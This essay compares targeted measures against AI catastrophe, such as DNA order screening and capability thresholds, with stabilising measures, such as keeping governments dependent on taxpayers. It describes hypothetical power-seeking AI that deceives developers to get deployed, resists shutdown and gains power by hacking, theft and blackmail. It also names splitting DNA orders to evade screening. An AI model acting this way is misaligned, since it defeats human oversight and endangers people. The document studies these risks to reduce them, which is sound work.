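# Reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI: blocking specific pathways or preserving stable social conditions

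## What the two approaches are

Advanced AI could contribute to a catastrophe by helping someone build a weapon, by acting against the wishes of the people who run it, or, more slowly, by taking over the work that makes ordinary people useful to those in power. People who want to lower these risks follow two broad strategies. One is to work out the steps by which a particular catastrophe would happen and block one of them, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. The other is to preserve the conditions that have made societies fairly safe so far, such as governments' dependence on taxpayers.

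Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, an executive of one such company, writes that responsible suppliers check each order for sequences associated with pathogens or toxins. If they find one, they investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Screening was long voluntary, and suppliers who skipped it could win business from those who did it. On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening a condition of federal research money. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, sets out the terms. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers, who must screen every order of 50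 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more, verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

Taxpayers matter for a different reason. A government that depends on taxes from its people's work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, because it loses revenue when they stop working or refuse to pay. If AI did most of the work and a handful of companies paid most of the tax, that reason would weaken. Someone who wants to preserve it might push for tax and ownership rules that keep public revenue dependent on large numbers of ordinary people. These rules would give a government a financial reason not to neglect its people or risk their lives in a war, without anyone having to predict which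 of these a future government might be tempted to do. They would not stop a person from ordering the DNA of a dangerous virus.

### Theories of change, catastrophes and threat models

A theory of change is a step-by-step account of how an action is supposed to achieve its goal. In the theory of change for DNA screening, someone who wants to start an epidemic gets laboratory advice from an AI system. They still need the pathogen's genetic material, so they order it. The supplier's software flags the order, the supplier refuses and reports it, and the plan fails.

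The worry about advice has some basis. The Decoder reported in *AI can now coach amateur virologists, and top tech leaders want Congress to act* that AI systems now outperform PhD-level virologists on questions about laboratory procedures. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal *Science*, gives two objections to the November policy. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that an attacker could buy many short pieces of DNA from several suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that people can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. Both critics identify the step that would fail, so a regulator knows what to repair.

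The argument for preserving governments' dependence on taxpayers relies on looser causal links. Governments need revenue from willing workers, so they keep treating people tolerably and make less reckless decisions about war, policing and dangerous technology than they otherwise would. Nobody can list all the decisions this might affect, which makes the measure hard to test but means it can also apply to dangers that no one has yet described.

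Catastrophic risk here means the chance of an event or process that kills a very large number of people or does comparable damage. An existential catastrophe is worse. It means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved, including permanent loss of control over its own future. People can survive an existential catastrophe of the second kind. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario planning to AI, counts permanent disempowerment and dystopia alongside extinction. It excludes a massive cyber attack or a "flash crash", a sudden market collapse caused by automated trading, because neither would directly threaten humanity's future. Such lesser events still affect the likelihood of an existential catastrophe. AI-made misinformation could weaken a society's ability to respond to other threats, while a bad accident could act as a warning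 and improve the response.

A threat model is a written description of one pathway to catastrophe, covering who or what acts, the steps involved, and the result. Convergence Analysis reviews a scheme by Hendrycks and colleagues that sorts threat models into malicious use, races to build AI, accidents inside organisations, and rogue AI systems. Each category can contain many scenarios. Kilian and colleagues, whose work Convergence Analysis also reviews, listed 14 uncertain features of the future, including how quickly capabilities spread and which region leads. These features have 47 possible values in total, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The team used expert forecasts to reduce these to four, which helps only to the extent that one trusts the experts.

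The counterpart of a threat model is a theory of victory, a description of how the world avoids existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis suggests that strategists may find theories of victory more useful, because it is easier to design a plan that reaches one outcome than one that avoids many. A good theory of victory should be plausible, actionable, and sustainable. Sustainability matters because risk accumulates. If the risk of existential catastrophe stays at 1% a year, the chance of at least one over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A plan therefore has to keep lowering the yearly risk, because holding it at a low level will fail in the long run.

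A *targeted intervention* is a measure meant to break one pathway, or a few, at a known step. The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), which the November policy replaced, called screening an "effective, targeted measure" against misuse of AI-enabled biotechnology. A *stabilising intervention* is a measure meant to preserve or strengthen background conditions, without relying on any one threat model. Background conditions are lasting features of a society, such as trust, working institutions and the incentives of power holders, that affect the likelihood of many catastrophes. Power holders are the people and organisations that control states, armies, large companies and AI systems.

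A rough test for telling the two approaches apart is whether anyone would still want a measure if its threat model turned out to be false. DNA screening, which blocks a specific pathway, would be a waste of money if engineered pathogens proved impossible to make. Having governments that need their citizens is a stable social condition, and it is hard to think of a single discovery that would make preserving it pointless.

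### Beckstead's distinction, and steps against paths

A similar distinction appeared in philosophy before it became a question about AI strategy. In his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Nick Beckstead (2013) separated broad attempts to shape the far future from targeted ones. His example of a broad attempt was improving education for talented young people, and his example of a targeted one was stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. He thought of these as the ends of a spectrum, with "teach our children to be good stewards of the future" somewhere in the middle.

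Beckstead wrote that broad attempts rely on "unforeseeable benefits from ripple effects". For example, if a doctor cures a child's blindness, the parents gain free time, the school spends less, the child grows up to produce more, and other people benefit in turn. Targeted attempts aim at a more specific effect or a narrow class of ripple effects. Beckstead did not claim to know where on the spectrum between the two the best opportunities lie. He wrote that no one knew how far ripple effects reach or how positive they are, and called this a major gap in knowledge.

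Beckstead later changed the distinction slightly. For a talk in July 2013, he contrasted work on specific pivotal challenges with work on humanity's capacity to meet a broad range of them. In *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017), an interview by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the contrast was between changes that matter greatly in a narrow range of scenarios and changes that help in many. The thesis and the interview can classify the same work differently. Spare hospital beds look targeted by the thesis's standard because their benefits are quite foreseeable, but they are general by the interview's standard because they help in many scenarios.

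*What is a 'broad intervention' and what is a 'narrow intervention'?* (Wiblin, 2015) lists six things people might mean by these terms. Two have lasted: the number of causal steps between a measure and its result, and the number of separate causal paths between them. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt (2015) called a measure direct if it has few steps and indirect if it has many, and narrow if it has few paths and broad if it has many.

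Often the two go together. EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a reference entry on a discussion site for people who try to do good effectively, offers bed nets as a measure with few steps and few paths: someone distributes a net, a family hangs it up, and mosquitoes can't reach the sleepers. Promoting peace has many steps and many paths. But the two measures can also come apart:

- *Many steps, few paths.* A foundation pays for research into a chip that reports where it is, so that inspectors can one day verify a treaty limiting the training of AI systems. The research must succeed, manufacturers must adopt the chip, governments must sign the treaty, inspectors must get access, and the limit must be set in the right place. All of this serves one path.
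- *Few steps, many paths.* A hospital buys backup generators and trains its staff to work from paper records. Little else has to happen, and the hospital can keep treating patients through a cyber attack, a war or a storm.

The difference affects the odds of success. If a plan has five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the whole plan works about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Four independent plans like this give roughly an 80% chance that at least one works. Real plans are seldom independent, though, and a single war might block all four. Cotton-Barratt was particularly suspicious of measures that are both indirect and narrow, because one mistake in the reasoning can make the whole measure fail. He also thought people should hold direct and narrow measures to a higher standard of proof, since proof is easier to get for them.

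Counting steps involves judgment. Wiblin suggested treating something as a step only if it is less than 99% likely to happen, and admitted that the result depends on how one groups events. Under his rule, twenty events that are each 99.5% likely would add no steps if counted separately, but would count as one step if grouped together, because the chance that all twenty happen is only about 90%.

Paths matter more than steps in distinguishing targeted interventions from stabilising ones. Stabilising interventions are also a narrower category than broad interventions in Beckstead's sense. For example, faster economic growth is a broad aim, but growth that comes from replacing workers quickly could damage the conditions that stabilising measures protect.

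### Sorting real measures

| Measure | What it acts on | Threat model it assumes | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | The purchase of genetic material | Someone builds a pathogen with AI advice | Targeted |
| Training AI systems to refuse weapons questions | The attacker's access to know-how | The same, or a chemical or cyber attack | Targeted |
| Isolating AI agents from the internet during tests | The system's access to outside computers | An AI system acts beyond its instructions | Targeted |
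| Vaccine research and hospital readiness | A society's capacity to absorb disease | Any pandemic, natural or engineered | Mixed |
| Incident reporting | What developers and officials know about failures | Depends on what people must report | Mixed |
| Independent audits of AI developers | Developers' conduct, and outsiders' trust in it | Depends on what auditors may examine | Mixed |
| Raising public revenue from many taxpayers | Governments' reasons to look after people | No single one | Stabilising |
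| Independent courts and free elections | Limits on power holders | No single one | Stabilising |

Some measures can fit either approach, depending on their scope. An auditor who checks an AI model against a fixed list of dangerous abilities does targeted work. If the same auditor may investigate anything and publish the findings, the public gains a source of information about developers that will still be useful when the list is out of date. Similarly, a duty to report biological misuse addresses one threat model, while a duty to report any serious failure can reveal problems that nobody had anticipated.

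A single measure can also mix the two approaches. Under the November policy, NTI explains, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, will audit a targeted measure by testing the screening software for weaknesses. Previously, suppliers vouched for themselves. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also argues for keeping records of every order, so that investigators could trace a threat that slipped past the screen, even one made of sequences that look harmless individually. Records therefore depend less than screening does on someone having foreseen the exact attack, although they help only against attacks that use bought DNA.

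Wiblin noticed another kind of mixture, in which a plan depends on a single step at first and can then succeed by many paths. Someone lobbying for a new education policy, for example, must first get the law changed. Similarly, a law on incident reporting fails completely if the legislature votes it down, but once in force it can help against dangers its sponsors never discussed.

Both approaches can use technical work, so they don't divide neatly into technical work and policy. Training an AI system to refuse a question is technical and targeted. Software that lets citizens check a vote count is also technical, but it strengthens an institution that matters in many crises. DNA screening combines technical work with policy, using software that recognises sequences and a federal rule that can bar violators from funding for up to five years.

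Both approaches can apply to sudden and slow catastrophes. Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy, state and culture as AI replaces people in them, has no single decisive moment, but one can still describe it as a sequence of steps. Companies replace workers, income from wages falls, the state comes to depend on taxes from a few AI companies, and officials lose their reasons to listen to everyone else. A measure aimed at one of those steps and justified only by that sequence would be targeted. A coup can take a single night, yet soldiers who refuse unlawful orders may stop it even if nobody predicted the plot. Whether a measure is targeted therefore depends partly on the argument for it. Two people can support the same tax rule, one to block a particular pathway and the other because it makes governments behave better in general.

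### Why the choice matters

Money, staff and political attention are limited, as the DNA policy shows. NTI notes that the White House issued it 15 months after the deadline set by an executive order, and that it leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. Closing that gap would take an act of Congress. NIST has to write the standards and verify the software, but its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". According to 王, Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted that the money would arrive in time, and Esvelt expected the policy to create a lot of work for biosafety officers. Gronvall considered screening necessary but one of many tools, and wanted more resources for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations that help whether a pandemic is natural or engineered.

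The philosopher Toby Ord has argued for moving money the other way, toward narrow interventions. According to the EA Forum's summary, he holds that broad interventions already receive tens of thousands of times more funding than narrow ones, so even people who disagree about the merits of the two should favour narrow work at the margin. This is a strong argument against adding to general spending on things like education, but a weaker one against stabilising measures designed with AI in mind. A total that large must be mostly ordinary public spending, so it is a poor guide to how much anyone spends on keeping power holders dependent on people.

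Some measures that help one approach undermine the other. If a government confines the most capable AI systems to a few guarded laboratories, fewer people can misuse them, but the few who control them can use them to do without everyone else's cooperation. If developers publish those systems for anyone to run, they spread power more widely but also make laboratory advice available to the attacker whom the DNA suppliers are trying to stop.

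## The case for blocking specific pathways

People who want to block a pathway describe it as a chain of steps, estimate how likely each step is once the earlier ones have happened, and act on the step that is easiest to prevent. DNA screening works this way, because checking orders at the companies that sell DNA is easier than watching everyone who might misuse it. The best-known attempt to estimate these probabilities for AI systems that seek power on their own account dates from 2021.

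### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, examines the argument that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking, research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. The worry is that power helps with almost any goal, so a system with a badly chosen goal would have a reason to seek it.

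Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming all the earlier ones were true. The measures in the last column are illustrations, since he set aside the question of how to lower the risk.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | What might lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% | Limits on computing power |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Narrower tools that do the same work |
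| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Research on training and testing |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Monitoring, gradual release |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Shutdown plans, secure infrastructure |
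| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Nothing obvious |

He found the third premise hardest to judge. A system might look safe because it is deceiving its developers, but for that it would have to care about being deployed, gain from it, and escape detection by people looking for deception. On the fourth, he expected smaller failures to serve as warnings and developers to have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He also thought that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, was still far from the disempowerment of everyone.

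The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Both figures are now dated, and they are more useful for illustrating the method than for estimating the risk today.

Halving the probability of any one premise halves the product, to about 2.6%, so the choice of which to target comes down to cost. If research could bring premise 3 from 40% to 20% for less money than monitoring would need to bring premise 4 from 65% to 32.5%, the money is better spent on research. For reductions of equal size in percentage points, the less likely premises are better targets. Taking one point off a 40% premise lowers the total by about 0.13 points, compared with about 0.05 for the 95% premise.

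All this assumes that changing one premise leaves the others unchanged, which may well be false. The inputs are also uncertain. When Carlsmith put in low and high estimates for each premise, the total risk ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. This uncertainty affects the comparison between premises less than it affects the total, since halving the probability of any premise halves the risk in either case. But that halving removes half a percentage point of risk at the low end of the range and twenty points at the high end, a large difference to anyone deciding whether to spend the money on AI at all. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turned Carlsmith's argument into a probabilistic model, partly so that people could estimate the value of policies while accounting for this kind of uncertainty.

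### From hazard to harm

Carlsmith's premises are too broad for an official to act on directly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) is more specific. It provides a flowchart for each of six risks, running from a hazard (a potential source of harm) through an event to its consequences.

In the biological example, the hazard is a biological design tool, which is AI software that helps people design biological agents. A company develops and releases the tool. A malicious person uses it to design an agent, then produces and releases the agent, and many people fall ill or die. Upstream measures limit what the tool can do, and downstream measures make a pandemic less likely or less severe. DNA screening would come between them, at the production stage.

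Chin found no credible claim that AI models had suggested a previously unknown way to make a biological weapon. Their role was to make existing steps easier. He offers a comparison with the 2001 anthrax attack in the United States, in which someone with sophisticated laboratory equipment and the skill to grow, dry and purify spores killed five people and infected 17 others. The fear is that AI could supply some of that skill to people who lack it. If so, many useful interventions have nothing to do with AI, and they also work against attackers who don't use it.

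The method suits some risks much better than others. In Chin's flowchart for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI that is good at many tasks. Such AI displaces workers, who can no longer afford what they need and eventually lose their autonomy. An upstream measure would have to stop people from building something most of them want, so he relies mostly on downstream measures, which manage how AI enters society and make sure people's needs are met. For geopolitical risk, the hazard is an already unstable world, and in the space for the event he wrote that it "could be triggered by any event". Planners can't guard against every possible event, which leaves only stabilising interventions.

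### Turning pathways into rules

Developers turn the analysis of a pathway into a rule mainly through *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. Suppose amateur attackers usually fail because they can't work out why an experiment went wrong. The developer then needs to test whether the model helps with that, for example by measuring whether novices with the model solve laboratory problems much more often than novices with a search engine. It also needs to commit to what it will do if they do, such as filtering the model's answers, checking who its customers are, and protecting the model's files from theft before release.

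According to Chin, most of the large developers' safety frameworks include capability tests of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. These correspond to three of Chin's six risks. The usual tests don't cover the other three, which are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. This is partly because a threshold has to be based on a particular ability that can be measured, and no single ability marks the point at which people stop mattering to an economy.

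A threshold also measures something narrower than risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compared AI practice with the five stages of established risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. The safety standard they prioritize defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. A capability test measures neither. If two models get the same score, but anyone can download one and only vetted laboratories can use the other, the first is probably much more dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues write that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with established frameworks and may even undermine them. They also note that planners have to begin by stating a system's intended use, which is awkward for a system meant to do many different things.

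A *safety case* covers more than a threshold does. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. In the laboratory example, a developer might argue that the model can't give novices useful help. If it can, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards stop novices from getting that help, and show how many skilled testers tried to get past the safeguards and for how long. Under a threshold alone, a model is acceptable until some test finds a dangerous ability, whereas a safety case requires the developer to give a reason for confidence, which outsiders can challenge at its weakest point. But a safety case only covers the dangers its writers thought of, so it misses any pathway they left off their list.

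Regulators have adopted the same method. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires risk scenarios, and Chin quotes its definition of risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a model could give rise to a systemic risk. According to Chin, the risks it names are cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The drafters chose the term "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Chin thinks the choice also matters because "threat" suggests an attacker, and some AI risks have none.

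Scenarios, thresholds and safety cases can support one another. The developer uses the scenario to decide which ability to test, and the threshold sets in advance when the developer must act. After the developer acts, outsiders can check the safety case. If the scenario is wrong, though, the developer may test for an ability that no attacker needs.

### Reasons to work this way

One advantage of blocking specific pathways is that people can test whether a measure works. An auditor can place a disguised order for part of a dangerous virus and see whether the supplier ships it. If suppliers miss 20% of such orders this year and 5% next year, they have improved. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a government has become more inclined to look after its people. However, the test only measures how well suppliers screen orders. Even if a supplier caught every disguised order for ten years,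 the results wouldn't show how many real attackers there were or whether any would have succeeded.

Blocking specific pathways also makes it clear who is responsible. If a certified supplier ships the order, the regulator knows which company to penalise, and the company's records show who approved it. This works less well when many parties contribute to the harm. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale AI risks, has a separate category for technology that no single institution is mainly responsible for creating. Penalising whoever broke a rule at one step has little effect in such cases, because everyone involved can truthfully say that their own contribution was small.

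Breaking one link is enough to close a pathway, so people can cooperate without agreeing about the rest of it. Someone who thinks AI helps attackers a great deal and someone who thinks it barely helps them can both support DNA screening. Most measures, however, weaken a link without breaking it. A barrier that stops nine attempts in ten leaves a tenth of the original risk, and two such barriers leave a hundredth if their failures are independent. Their failures are often correlated, because an attacker clever enough to pass one barrier is more likely than most to pass the other.

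Narrow work is also more neglected. In Toby Ord's comparison, broad interventions receive tens of thousands of times as much money as narrow ones, which matters because of diminishing returns. If each doubling of a field's budget buys about the same improvement, the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already there. When broad work has 10,000 times the funding, an extra dollar does as much good there only if doubling the whole broad field would be worth 10,000 times as much as doubling the narrow one. That condition is very demanding, so even someone who rejects the assumption about returns quite strongly can still favour narrow work.

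The argument has two limits. A field may have little money because it has few projects worth funding, in which case more money would achieve little. The comparison also averages over all narrow work, although some pathways have many funders and others have none. A foundation choosing between DNA screening and the physical security of AI laboratories would need figures for each, which Ord's ratio doesn't provide.

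### Pathways nobody listed

Blocking only the pathways people have thought of gives no protection against the others. Chin says that his six risks are not exhaustive and that each flowchart shows just one of many scenarios. Carlsmith had a related doubt about his own argument, which struck him as "a very specific way things could go". He expected such visions of the future to be generally wrong, often for reasons nobody discussing them had considered. He added that the people he talked to most about AI risk were already worried about it.

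One reply is to design the list to cover every case. *TASRA* sorts harms with a decision tree based on who made the technology and whether it did what they intended. Chin summarises its six types as diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponisation and state weaponisation. If the tree is exhaustive, every future harm fits one of these types. This helps with brainstorming, because a planner can look for harms to fill any empty category. It doesn't help much with prevention, because a planner who knows that a future disaster will be "worse than expected" still has no specific step to block.

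Another reply is that a good list usually includes most of what matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who had listed the ways humanity might survive AI, used the example of a friend invited to a party. The friend might stay away because of illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancelled. Some other reason is possible, but if the friend does stay away, the reason will probably be on the list. If the comparison holds, unlisted pathways add only a little to the risk.

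People know why guests miss parties because they have been to a lot of parties, but nobody has lived through the arrival of AI systems more capable than humans. The party comparison therefore fits DNA orders, where suppliers have long experience of customers and fraud, better than it fits the loss of control over such systems. Targeted work can reduce the number of pathways it misses by keeping part of its budget for finding new ones. A team that studies near misses and adds pathways every year will still miss some, but fewer than a team working from a fixed list.

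### Multiplying premises

Carlsmith named three ways in which multiplying the probabilities of premises can mislead. People may not fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat linked events as separate. The answer may depend on how many premises there are. And the conclusion may be true even if one of the premises is false. He cited the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for making an event look improbable by cutting it into many stages.

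The number of premises in an argument affects the probability people assign to its conclusion. A cautious person who never gives any premise a probability above 90% can give an argument with six premises at most 53%. If the same person splits each premise in two, the limit drops to 28%, although nothing about the world has changed.

Carlsmith tested his estimate by rewriting the argument with three premises instead of six. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. This is only mildly reassuring because, as he admitted, he was by then used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that someone who skips the steps and directly estimates the chance of catastrophe may make the opposite error and overlook how many things have to happen first.

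Other routes to catastrophe are the more serious problem, because estimating one route carefully doesn't reveal them. Carlsmith called his figure a lower bound for this reason, and thought he might add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that didn't match his premises. His adjusted figure would still leave out whole classes of catastrophe, including those in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* proposed a model that adds up several kinds of catastrophe, both with and without a loss of control over AI. It estimated that the chance of existential catastrophe if people keep control is comparable to the chance if they lose it. If that's roughly right, a plan built only on Carlsmith's premises leaves out a large part of the danger.

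Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne apply the same method starting from survival. They describe four "survival stories": AI never becomes extremely powerful for technical reasons, society bans the dangerous research, AI systems turn out to share human values, or people can detect and disable the ones that don't. Catastrophe happens only if all four fail. If each had a 70% chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.7⁴, or 24%. This estimate is too high if the list omits a survival story, whereas Carlsmith's is too low if it omits a pathway to catastrophe.

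Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, therefore treats the premise method as giving a lower bound on the risk and the survival stories as giving an upper bound, and recommends combining them. He also identifies a missing survival story, in which many superhuman AI systems exist and those that share human values restrain the rest. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed to add it. In the invented example above, a fifth story with the same 70% chance of failing would lower the risk from 24% to 17%.

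Bounds like these are only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate them. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) distinguishes risk from uncertainty and warns of the philosophical limits of "linear" models, which treat the obstacles to catastrophe as successive layers. He also argues that the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears to someone with no view about the probabilities.

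The objection matters less to someone choosing which link to break than to a forecaster. Halving the probability of premise 3 still halves the risk from Carlsmith's pathway, whatever other pathways there are. But the effect on total risk can be smaller. If this pathway accounted for 5 percentage points of a 15-point total, halving it would remove only a sixth of the total risk.

### Actors who change route

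Attackers adapt when a pathway is blocked, for example by splitting a DNA order among several suppliers, a trick Kevin Esvelt warned of. Suppose an attacker will try only once, with a 10% chance of success by one route and a 6% chance by another. Completely blocking the better route lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, but a planner who looked only at that route would claim to have eliminated the risk.

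The lesson applies with more force to AI systems that act against people's wishes. Carlsmith contrasts them with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist cleanup. A capable system that sought power would resist efforts to stop it, and his list of possible means includes hacking, theft, investment, persuasion, blackmail, and paying people to work for it. If banks made theft harder, the system could still earn money honestly.

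The usual answer is to block a step that every route shares. Chin's measures against sudden loss of control mostly come early, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated AI research. He offers few measures for after a superintelligent system exists. For engineered pathogens, early detection and hospital readiness apply at the end of the route, because people get sick whichever suppliers were used. It is therefore often best to act before the routes divide or after they rejoin, even if a step in between is easier to block.

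Blocking one route also hinders attackers who switch to another, because the second route is usually slower, harder or easier to notice. Otherwise they would have chosen it first. In the example with two routes, the block still removed 40% of the risk. That reduction may be worth funding, as long as nobody counts it as removing all of the risk.

### The doomed climber

A stranger objection is that targeted safety work might cause a large failure by preventing small ones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) argue in *AI safety* that, under certain assumptions, some safety measures do more harm than good. They ask the reader to imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which will improve her grip and help her climb higher but won't stop her from eventually falling. A fall from four feet might break a few bones, while a fall from higher up might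 kill her, so it would be wrong to give her the chalk.

Applied to AI, the argument of Cappelen and colleagues has four premises:

- A safety failure will certainly happen. They suggest counting as a failure any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to reach before it first fails.
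- If an action is expected to make things worse, people shouldn't take it.

They apply this argument only to technologies that grow more powerful because a safety measure lets their development continue, not to safety in general. Sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous later, and locking a door doesn't make burglars stronger.

In one of the three kinds of reply the paper considers, an optimist argues that safety could improve faster than danger grows, so failure is not certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices. They add that safety gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, while a powerful system can do damage without being precise. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief lapse would be enough for failure, and later lapses would be worse.

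Others accept that the first failure will be worse but think people should consider the whole course of events. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, when people can prevent only the attack on the village. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but people should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village, but reply that nobody can be sure an AI catastrophe is inevitable. The village's destruction might also lead the town to protect itself.

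The remaining reply is to limit the damage from a catastrophe. The paper does not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI system is about to release, unless they encourage faster development of powerful AI. According to the paper, such measures probably could not keep up with a very powerful system, but measures that make a catastrophe both less likely and less severe could be a great idea.

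The argument depends heavily on the assumption that failure is certain, and even the version of it that puts probabilities on everything else keeps that assumption. Suppose that without a safety measure AI is certain to cause a failure that kills 10,000 people. With the measure, there is a 50% chance that it never fails, and otherwise it fails later and kills more. The measure saves lives on average if the later failure would kill fewer than 20,000. If the later failure would kill a million, the measure has to bring the chance of it below 1%. That standard is hard to meet, so the argument deserves an answer. But the calculation also assumes that the early failure would prevent the later one. If companies keep building AI after 10,000 deaths, the larger failure may still follow.

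The disagreement is partly about what people do after an accident. In their work on survival stories, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that preventing accidents removes warnings that could win support for a ban on dangerous AI research. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, find the idea appealing but see several problems with relying on accidents. They consider it ethically doubtful to let serious harm become more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come or may not be needed. Companies can describe an accident as a fixable glitch. Serious warnings may never arrive, because a deceptive system could behave well until it was too powerful to stop. They also point out that people learn how to prevent large accidents by preventing small ones. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to critics that they don't support causing accidents, or allowing them in the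 morally relevant sense. They want more effort to go into using an accident to win policy changes once it has happened.

Targeted work could reduce risk by less than a simple calculation suggests, as Carlsmith's estimates illustrate. He expected serious incidents to lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and he assumed some of this response when he gave his fourth and fifth premises fairly moderate probabilities. Suppose better safeguards halve premise 4, from 65% to 32.5%, but mainly prevent the clumsy failures that would have alarmed people. If premise 5 then rises from 40% to 60%, the total probability falls to 3.9%, rather than the 2.6% expected if premise 5 stayed at 40%. The safeguards would still reduce the total unless premise 5 rose to 80% or more.

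The objection applies best to techniques that make AI systems more reliable and therefore easier to sell. Sterri and Skjelbred mention training with human feedback, which has arguably been crucial to AI's commercial success. The objection applies poorly to DNA screening, which doesn't help AI systems become more powerful, though a reputation for safety could still attract investment. A commenter on a forum post of the climber paper's abstract objected that it overlooks the main measure some safety advocates want, which is to pause or halt development (in the paper's terms, to bring the climber down). When a measure does help AI advance, developers can keep some of the value of a warning by publishing the attacks they blocked and the failures they caught in testing, so that people can learn what went wrong before anyone dies.

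## The case for preserving the conditions that make power serve people

Chin found that gradual loss of control has few early steps to block. People who favour stabilising measures start by asking why governments and companies treat ordinary people tolerably well now, and whether those reasons would still hold if AI did most of the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest pessimistic answer in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system plotting to take it, because people keep choosing AI wherever it is cheaper or better.

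### Control by choice and control by need

The argument starts from the claim that the economy, the state and culture broadly give people what they want today, but that nothing guarantees they will continue to. Kulveit and colleagues call a system "aligned" to the extent that it satisfies what people want, and they use the word for whole societies as well as for AI.

People keep these systems aligned in two ways. They exercise explicit control deliberately, when they vote, strike, boycott a company or refuse to work in an industry they dislike. Implicit control arises without anyone voting for it, because the systems can't run without people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all wanted to earn money, and the customer has money to spend because somebody needs the customer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the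 economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of it for over a century.

States depend on people for taxes, administration and defence. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and they can refuse an order or stand aside during a revolt. Culture also depends on people, because ideas and customs spread from person to person. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their community failed. This limited the harm that terrible ideologies could do, though it never prevented them.

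Kulveit and colleagues think implicit control is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. For the same reason, it is hard to test. Researchers can compare states that depend on their people to different degrees, as they do when studying oil states, but no state has ever run without human workers.

### When the need goes away

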